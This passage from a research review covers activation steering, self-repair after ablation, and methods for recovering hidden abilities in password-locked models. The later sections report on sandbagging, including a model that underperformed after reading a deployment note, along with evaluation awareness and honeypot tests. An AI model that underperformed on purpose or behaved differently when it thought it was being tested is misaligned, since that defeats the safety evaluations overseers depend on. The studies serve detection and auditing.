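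The researchers measured the gap between steering's effect and the prompt's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. In the layer where they made the edit, ordinary steering scored above 1, so it left the activations further from the prompted ones than no edit would have. Later layers partly corrected the difference, and the score fell below 1.

Their replacement lets the strength depend on the activation h at each token:

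h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

where z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine which tokens receive a large edit. They trained versions that act at every layer to match the activations from successful prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, the result was closer to the prompted activations than equivalent prompts with different wording were to each other. When the researchers matched coherence to that of prompted responses, these edits scored slightly higher than prompting for the intended personality in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7) and clearly higher in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6).

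This shows that steering can produce states close to those that actual prompts produce. It is weaker evidence about what the model does with those states, because an edit at every layer can supply the results of later layers instead of leaving the model to compute them. Adding the edit at only one layer and observing the later layers would test this better.

For some instructions about the format of a response, a single direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations. Training the same kind of edit to produce the right output, rather than to match those activations, often worked much better. Mistral-7B followed 63% of the instructions with an output-trained edit at one layer, compared with 22% with the edit meant to match the activations and 62% with prompting. Since both edits take the same form, the more successful one probably did not match the prompted activations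 any better.

### Whether an effect follows the meaning of the edited value

A steering vector may carry a concept such as "socially expected", or it may just favour the letter that labels that answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built their vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that carries the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for that answer.

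Steering mostly favoured the old letters. Under the original assignment of letters to meanings, it raised the log-odds of the target by 4.63 relative to random edits. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the effect on the old letters was still 3.00, but the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33. The effect on the old letters was larger than the effect on the intended meanings in all five new assignments.

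Gao and colleagues isolated the few directions to which the letter scores were most sensitive. The vector's component along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the letters. That effect almost vanished when they built the vector from activations recorded before the answer options appeared.

The results varied with the model and the subject. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options and the type of label, Qwen followed the meaning more than the old label, unlike the other three models. On another set of questions about social behaviour, the combined results for all four models also favoured the meaning. The answer format could matter too, since an existing refusal vector strongly affected multiple-choice answers but did not make two Llama models refuse more in free text.

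Shih and colleagues ran a similar test with function vectors, assigning the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then to the other. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The steering effect did not switch labels when the assignment changed, and in Qwen most of the effect was a fixed push towards one label.

These tests can show that a vector is tied to particular words, but even a vector that tracks the meaning of an answer may not work as a state for further computation. In the quaternion task, the edited sign had to combine with the next move to give the right result. Testing a steered concept in the same way would require a later operation with a known result. For example, after changing "Monday" to "Thursday" inside the model, a researcher could ask which day comes two days later and which comes one day earlier, and check whether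 the answers are Saturday and Wednesday.

Shih and colleagues also built function vectors for the fine-tuned quaternion model, where they already knew a location at which the sign could be edited. The vectors produced the intended next sign in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for a direct edit at that location. They were 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and only 6% to 13% of their squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vectors did not work by writing directly to the same location.

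The geometry does not settle this. The cosine between the two edits was about 0.25, so a function vector 2.19 times as long as the direct edit contains roughly 0.25 × 2.19 ≈ 0.55 of it. That part could account for much of the effect, as a small part of Gao's vectors accounted for nearly all of their effect. Separately applying the parts of the function vector inside and outside the 16 dimensions would show which one changes the sign.

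## Backup routes and recovery after a component is removed

Unlike steering, which adds a signal to a model, ablation removes one. Ablating an important component often barely changes the output because later components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. If a component is inactive on ordinary text and starts working only after another is removed, the ablation has activated a dormant pathway. But much of self-repair comes from components that were already active before the ablation.

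### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small does the task with the names Mary and John. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. Two further heads, the negative name movers, make the right name less likely in the intact model.

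The recovery is large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference between the two names by only about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A component's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the logit difference, excluding its influence on later components.

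McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual sentences. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised the score of the model's original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. Together, such changes typically restored about 70% of the lost effect. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so its training never directly rewarded it for coping with missing parts.

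Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, but in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while models processed ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has recovered 0.3, or 60%.

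Many heads in later layers were partly repaired in this sense, but the amount of recovery varied, even for the same head. It could be almost nothing on one token and more than the original loss on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

### Recovery without a new route

Some of the recovery is arithmetic. Just before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final activation by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a helpful head usually makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it, and no later component changes its output, then

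change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 − 10 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The division has recovered 0.19, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough guide. The importance of rescaling depends on the task. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models judging statements true or false, and attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation at its original values on the names task, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their growth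 in importance.

A later component can also appear to repair the loss by lowering the correct token's score less than it did before. Suppose a head adds x to that score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Pythia-160M, they identified the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron typically lowered the correct token's score before the removal and lowered it less afterwards. The neurons varied with the text, and none ranked among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

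GPT-2's two negative name movers behave similarly, suppressing a name less once the name movers stop promoting it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the names task to these heads.

This kind of opposition is common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary documents. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer would therefore also weaken the correction, which would look like repair. GPT-2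 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads.

### Whether the backup heads are dormant

The backup heads are the best candidates for dormant pathways, and Gong and colleagues describe them that way. They also showed that these heads account for part of the recovery. After removing the name movers, they fixed the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the heads' direct contribution, perhaps because other components adjusted in turn.

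But the eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before anyone removed anything, so they were not dormant as a group. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured how much the model depends on individual backup heads, with and without the name movers. The heads labeled "backup" behaved in three different ways. One head in layer 10 was nearly dormant until the name movers were removed, when its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A head in layer 11 switched from harming the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Three others had about the same effect in both conditions.

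A head that is silent on the names task may be active on other text. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads copying names in more general text. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read directly, the backup heads began copying names too, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. On this account, the earlier heads normally copy the name and write something that marks the copying as done for later heads. Without the earlier heads, the original signal remains and a later head responds to it. That later head would be dormant on the names task but still active on some of the text the model trained on.

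Ahmad and colleagues argue that even the apparent takeover is usually a fixed response to a changing input. In each of four chat models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's preference for "true" or "false". They then set those neurons to a series of values between their activity on a true statement and on its false counterpart. A dose λ of 1 means the normal value, 0 means the midpoint, and −1 means the value from the opposite statement. They measured a later component's contribution E to the right verdict at each dose and fitted

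E = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that component on that kind of statement. A negative γ makes it a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the original signal weakens.

A backup with a switch should stay at its resting value until the signal falls far enough and then rise, whereas a fixed response should change linearly with the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 typically predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within about 9% of the full range of response. On GPT-2's names task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

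This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in those components, but a straight line doesn't rule out dormancy. If c = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1 and contributes 1 at a dose of 0, which would look just like a dormant backup turning on. Stronger evidence against dormancy is that many counterweights already oppose the verdict in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma, for example, lowered the logit difference by 2.1 before any intervention, so components like it are part of the model's normal computation.

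### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects how much repair researchers see. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, in this case over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that the head is outputting a name but no longer identifies a particular one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, usually drawn at random.

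The dose scale shows how these methods can disagree about the same component. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, and a later counterweight contributes −λ to the right verdict. On the true statement, the methods give:

| Replacement for the neuron's value | New value | Dose | Counterweight's contribution | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
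| None | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean of the two statements | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled from the false statement | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

The counterweight follows the same rule in every row. Zero ablation gives the largest repair because it removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron beyond its value on the false statement. On the false statement, zero ablation moves the neuron from 1 to 0, a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. The counterweight's contribution then falls from −1 to −2, and there is no repair. In real models the response levels off at doses beyond −1, so the 3 in the last row is probably too high.

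Rescaling also depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it helped most. Normalisation amplified the remaining scores on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been helping.

Each method can also take the model outside its natural distribution, so a backup that appears only under zero ablation is weaker evidence of a real alternative route than one that appears under all three methods.

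### Two components that hide each other

Single ablations can fail completely when two components do the same job. Let s be 1 when the sentence contains a name to copy, and consider two small networks:

Duplicate: A = s, B = s, output = min(1, A + B)

Backup: A = s, B = ReLU(s − A), output = A + B

In the duplicate network both components are always active. In the backup network, B is silent whenever A works. With s = 1, the results are:

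| Removed | Activity of B in the duplicate network | Activity of B in the backup network | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both the duplicate network and the backup network, removing A or B alone has no effect, and removing both destroys the behaviour. The separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the whole effect is an interaction. Only the backup network contains a dormant pathway, but these removals produce the same outputs in both networks. A researcher can distinguish the two by recording B before anything is removed, or by removing A while holding B at its intact value. With B held, the output stays at 1 in the duplicate network and falls to 0 in the backup network.

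Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It identified GPT-2's backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the researcher must already know which components to remove before testing the heads, in this case the name movers.

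Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues showed in June 2026 that standard activation patching mixes such interactions into every component's score. They damaged a head in a normal run, using its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and separately restored its normal output in a run on that altered prompt. The two effects differ by the interaction:

effect of damaging = effect of restoring + interaction

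Damaging the strongest name mover reduced the logit difference by 0.29, while restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58, so the interaction was about −2.28. The head ranked twelfth among GPT-2's heads by the effect of damage and first by the effect of restoration. Restoration can also understate a head's role. Heads that detect a repeated name barely raised the logit difference when restored alone, because the altered prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

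Interactions between groups can be just as large. Damaging the 26 heads in Wang's circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but damaging all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads pushed the logit difference towards the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong name by 1.08 when it was damaged. Whether these heads help or hurt the task therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

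Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare the problem to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. The puzzle goes away if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

The researchers did the equivalent in GPT-2 by holding some later components at their normal values while patching earlier ones. Under the usual scoring, the backup heads had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). When the researchers averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). The 0.74 score is also evidence against calling the backup heads dormant, because it comes from patching them while the name movers were still working.

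Holding components fixed measures how much the name movers contribute in the intact model, when nothing takes over from them. It does not predict what the model will do without them. It also creates a combination that doesn't occur in normal runs, in which the name movers are removed but later heads behave as if they were still there.

Redundancy may also explain why searches for a circuit disagree. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with common and rare tokens had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated searches with the same kind of token. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A connection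 missing from a published circuit may therefore be an active duplicate that the search happened to discard.

### Models that correct themselves while being steered

Recovery can also happen in the text a model writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they boosted an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature, such as one for human body positions, at every token. They set the strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the answers and looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right".

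With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and both restarted and improved in 3.8%. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. This comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training or architecture, and it doesn't count cases where a model returns to the subject without announcing it. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

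The researchers then found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. The first attempts were about as relevant as before. Removing random features with similar activity gave a success rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error, so the reduction was specific to the 26. Most of the restarts still occurred, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

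Thousands of unsteered answers contained no restarts, but ordinary text can trigger them without any edit to the activations. The restarts therefore do not show that steering triggers a hidden monitor that ordinary inputs never use. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the unsteered model the off-topic openings of steered answers as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

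It is less clear why the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. Steered text scored 54.5 for relevance after a restart, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage, and 8.7 with no such passage. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. But they took the restarts from episodes in which the model had recovered, which would raise the 54.5 score even if restarting had no special effect.

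### What would show buffering

In organisms, a buffer reduces the effects of many disturbances, but the evidence for self-repair in language models is mostly narrower. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as losing the name movers. After these removals, growth in a head's importance no longer identified the backup heads (AUROC about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing). The backup heads respond to the loss of particular heads, much as one tomato gene covers for a close relative, rather than to damage in general.

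Researchers often remove a component, see which others compensate, and call those the backups. Selecting components this way can also make the compensation look more purposeful than it is. Random disturbances, like the mutations in the yeast studies, would avoid this bias. A real buffer should keep the outputs closer to normal than they would be if the buffer were held at its undisturbed value, even when the disturbance would otherwise have improved the model's answer. Rescaling would probably fail this test, because it amplifies the remaining scores whether they are right or wrong.

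The steering experiment is closer to this design, because the researchers randomly sampled the features used to disturb the model from a filtered list. But it largely measured a response to text the model had already written. To test for buffering of the internal state, a researcher could supply a fixed, on-topic answer, steer the model as it reads the answer, and measure how far the final activations move with and without the 26 features. If the activations move further without the features, the features reduce the disturbance itself. If the activations move equally far in both cases, the features probably help the model notice a bad answer.

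## Models whose hidden ability is known in advance

If an edit improves a model's answers, it may have revealed an ability or supplied one. Researchers rarely know which abilities an ordinary model had before the edit, so they can instead hide an ability in a model themselves and score each method by how much of it the method recovers. Most of this work concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters because developers use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

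### Locking an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it answer well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't provide the ability itself. For translation from French, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

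To make a password-locked model, they fine-tuned a model on two kinds of examples. If the prompt contained a password, the training answer was a good one. If it didn't, the answer came from a much weaker model. A researcher then tries to restore the good answers without the password. Later papers score the attempt as

recovery = (accuracy after the attempt − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

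so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

These locks may be unusually easy to open, because the researchers added them to models that already had the ability. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models that were locked from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations.

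### Steering a locked model

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of the models had a second defence called circuit-breaking, which retrains a model so that, when the password is absent, its activations point away from their original values. Two later papers describe the steering results differently. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports a general failure of steering and says that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) says only that steering largely fails on the circuit-broken models.

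Le and colleagues steered models by replacing an activation's component along one direction, v, rather than adding a fixed vector to the activation. The direction v runs from the average activation without the password to the average with it, and they set the component to its average value with the password. They estimated the direction and the value from about 40 pairs of prompts, made this edit at five layers and tested it on new questions. In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning. Editing along random directions recovered almost nothing.

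The lock behaves like a threshold, which may explain why weaker edits fail. In one small Qwen model, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moves it only 29% of the way, and this recovered 34% of the hidden accuracy on average.

Tan and colleagues found that editing a single layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, counting recovery of at least 0.7 as success. They propose that early layers encode along v whether to underperform, and that a later layer uses this information to determine the answer. An edit should therefore work only between those two steps. The layer that changed the value along v most was a good predictor of the best layer to edit (correlation 0.84). The first and last layers where an edit would work were harder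 to predict. In one Llama run, the largest change came at layer 15 and the answer was determined near layer 22, but the edit worked at layers 11 to 19.

These results are good evidence that the direction controls the lock. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can work along a direction the model does not use on its own, but they do not test whether theirs does. Their method of finding the direction offers some protection, because an average difference gives no weight to anything the password leaves unchanged. It would therefore exclude the dormant unit in Makelov's three-unit network. But the edit leaves the rest of the activation in its locked state, and the combination could activate a silent unit, as a mean-difference vector did in Grant's four-number network.

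In the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, the single-layer edit failed in all 15 runs, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They also fitted a more flexible edit, which brought the activations very close to those with the password, especially along v, but recovered nothing. They attribute this to the retrained layers, which alter the activation again after each edit.

On Hofstätter's circuit-broken model, the original edit appeared to recover 89% of the hidden accuracy based on the answer letter alone. When the model had to write freely, its text was often incoherent, and the edit actually recovered only 35%.

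A second method worked on both kinds of lock. Tan and colleagues stored the keys and values that attention computes for the password and inserted them at every layer while the model read a question without the password. They prove that the model then performs the same computation as if someone had typed the password, which guarantees full recovery. The edit therefore uses the normal pathway and reveals nothing that a prompt would not.

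Stored values from a password with the wrong digits, or from an unrelated string in the same format, worked just as well. By the same proof, typing those strings would also unlock the model, even though the researchers never trained it to accept them.

### Adding noise and removing heads

Random noise can't teach a model the answers, but it might disrupt whatever makes the model withhold them. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to models' weights rather than their activations. They tried 100 noise strengths with five random draws and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models answering normally and between 1.18 and 10.29 for underperforming models. A classifier that used only this ratio was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training.

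In one case, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody had told it to underperform, but it then solved only two thirds of a set of 30 problems. With noise added, two versions of the model solved all 30.

A large ratio does not always mean that a lot of knowledge was hidden. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model with a ratio of 10.29 must have scored below 10% without noise. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so noise that only stopped this model from avoiding the right answer would raise its accuracy more than 2.5 times without revealing any knowledge. The mathematics results are more convincing because guessing rarely solves such problems. The ratio on those problems was 1.80 for a Llama model told to underperform and 1.14 for the same model answering normally.

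Later tests of noise were less successful. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested it on two locked models and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 where they did not. Noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden accuracy in the eleven models that Le and colleagues tested. Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of about 2 when the lock was an instruction in the prompt, so a trained lock may be harder to disrupt. However, the two password-locked models in the original study had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0, so the type of lock can't be the whole explanation.

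Removing components is more selective than adding noise. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads in the same models when told to answer correctly and when told to answer wrongly. They linked two heads if their outputs varied together across 400 questions, then sorted the heads into groups with many links. When the models underperformed, these groups had fewer links within them.

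They then set the heads that had lost the most links to zero at the last token of the prompt. In all four models, this recovered more accuracy than the average of 20 random selections of heads, even when the random heads came from the same layers or had similar numbers of links. Accuracy on models told to answer correctly fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Setting a head to zero adds no information about the answer, so the edit can't have taught the models anything. It may only have kept the instruction to answer wrongly from taking effect, which would not help against a trained lock.

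### An audit with two hidden underperformers

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were hiding abilities. One model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller Llama model on many tasks unless it received a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was a change in the prompt's indentation. The other three were not hiding abilities, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

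In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, vary prompts and examine activations. In the second, they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was underperforming:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
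| Baobab | Honest | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Its probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules required a probability of at least 90% for an accusation to count as correct. In an easier practice game, the team had identified one of two underperforming models and made no false accusations.

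Cedar misled the blue team because it had learned to copy a real weaker model, so its errors looked natural. The team misjudged Yew because it was that weaker model with extra layers that did nothing, which led them to expect too much of it. The team also used probes, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores, but they also reacted to the double negatives that the red team had trained Baobab to use, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the results.

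Training on one correct demonstration of a task was the most effective method. It fully restored the hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges and got that result only after the game. But the training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and a small Llama model that the blue team knew was honest gained the same amount on a set of reasoning tasks.

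### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Oak improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges after one demonstration, but by only 13 with its password. The password accounts for little more than a third of the gain. The rest could be something Oak learned from the demonstration, or an ability that neither the password nor an ordinary prompt brings out. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which favoured large gains.

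In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from a demonstration. Most models reached nearly 100% after training, whether or not they had a hidden ability.

The type of training isn't enough to tell whether it revealed a hidden ability or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can add new behaviour, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of information about a task training stores in the weights. Revealing a hidden ability should take few bits, although a model with a hidden ability and one with no ability can score the same before training.

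Learning speed is another clue to hidden knowledge. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned to match medical terms with their codes, and they learned a pair fastest if they already had some knowledge of it that did not reliably show in their answers.

Experiments can also limit what a model could learn from the method. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker Llama model. The locked models scored higher than the Llama model, so their performance can't have come entirely from its answers. They still scored below their level with the password, so training on poor demonstrations can leave part of a hidden ability unrevealed.

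Another control used demonstrations from the same weak model that the locked models had learned to imitate. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of four tasks, so small gains can occur even when the demonstrations are no better than the locked model's own answers.

Another control is to apply the same method to a model that never had the ability. The small Llama model in the audit partly served this purpose, and its 10-point gain shows how much one demonstration can help a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. But it had about a ninth as many weights as Cedar and Oak, and a larger model may learn more from the same example. The original model that the red team used to make Cedar and Oak would be a better comparison for deliberate underperformance, but it can't show what teaching alone would achieve because it already has the ability.

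Researchers can also restrict the edit itself. A vector trained on the correct answers has room to store them, since the answers to 100 four-option questions take up 200 bits and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536. Success on the training questions is therefore weak evidence, and the test has to use new ones. Le and colleagues used the same edit for every new question. If the correct letters are evenly spread, an edit that only favoured one letter would score about 25%, far below the unlocked models' scores.

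They also estimated the direction from grade-school science questions and used it on questions about hazardous biology and computer security. It recovered about 90% of the hidden accuracy, although the science questions could hardly have taught the model those subjects. In a test on science questions, two examples each of locked and unlocked behaviour were enough to recover 97%. These results are strong evidence that the knowledge came from the model.

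The direction depended on how the researchers had hidden the ability. A direction found by telling a model to underperform recovered almost none of the ability in a model that had been locked by training. An auditor would therefore need a few examples of honest behaviour under the same kind of lock, which may be hard to get from a model that always underperforms.

### Abilities that appear under an edit before a prompt

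Researchers can also look for hidden abilities while a model is still learning. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained five small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, a combination the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some models succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for a concept such as "blue", all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

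The same edits failed earlier in training, so they can't have supplied the whole ability. To see what the models still had to learn, Park and colleagues took a fully trained model's prompt-processing part and put it into earlier versions of the model. These versions produced the right images from ordinary prompts starting at about the stage of training when edits began to work. This suggests that later training mainly connected the prompt to an ability the models already had.

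Park and colleagues could also reach that ability without the edit. The prompts in this experiment were numbers, and pushing the number for blue beyond its usual value worked from about the same stage as the edits. So an unusual prompt could use the pathway even though ordinary prompts did not.

A similar experiment with photographs of faces is more consistent with an ability that only edits can reach. The training images showed women without hats and men with and without them. Edits could make the model produce women with hats from about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still could not after two million. The comparison did not include exaggerated prompts, so it doesn't rule out that some prompt would have worked.

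### What a password cannot test

A password-locked model uses its hidden ability when the input contains the password. Greenblatt and colleagues state that such models are meant only to test whether a method finds abilities that some prompt can elicit. Recovering 100% of the hidden ability therefore doesn't show that a method can find a pathway that no input uses. It also doesn't show that the edit restored the pathway the password opens, since a different pathway could produce the same answers.

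A researcher could use the password to test this last point by repeating Liu and Chen's clamping test on the edited model, taking each neuron's normal range from prompts with the password. If the hidden ability disappeared, the edit would probably depend on activity that the password does not produce. If the ability remained, a pathway that keeps neurons within their normal ranges could still be responsible.

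## What safety audits can conclude from edits to internals

With a password-locked model, researchers can check the result of an edit against the ability they hid. A developer auditing a new model before release has no known hidden ability to check against, and the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves well partly for that reason, its good results may not carry over to real use.

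Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied this problem by editing activations. It steers a model away from its internal representation of being tested and measures how often the model then misbehaves. It publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the method in detail. The main test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to do something wrong in its own interest, such as deleting evidence of its misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the situation looked like a test.

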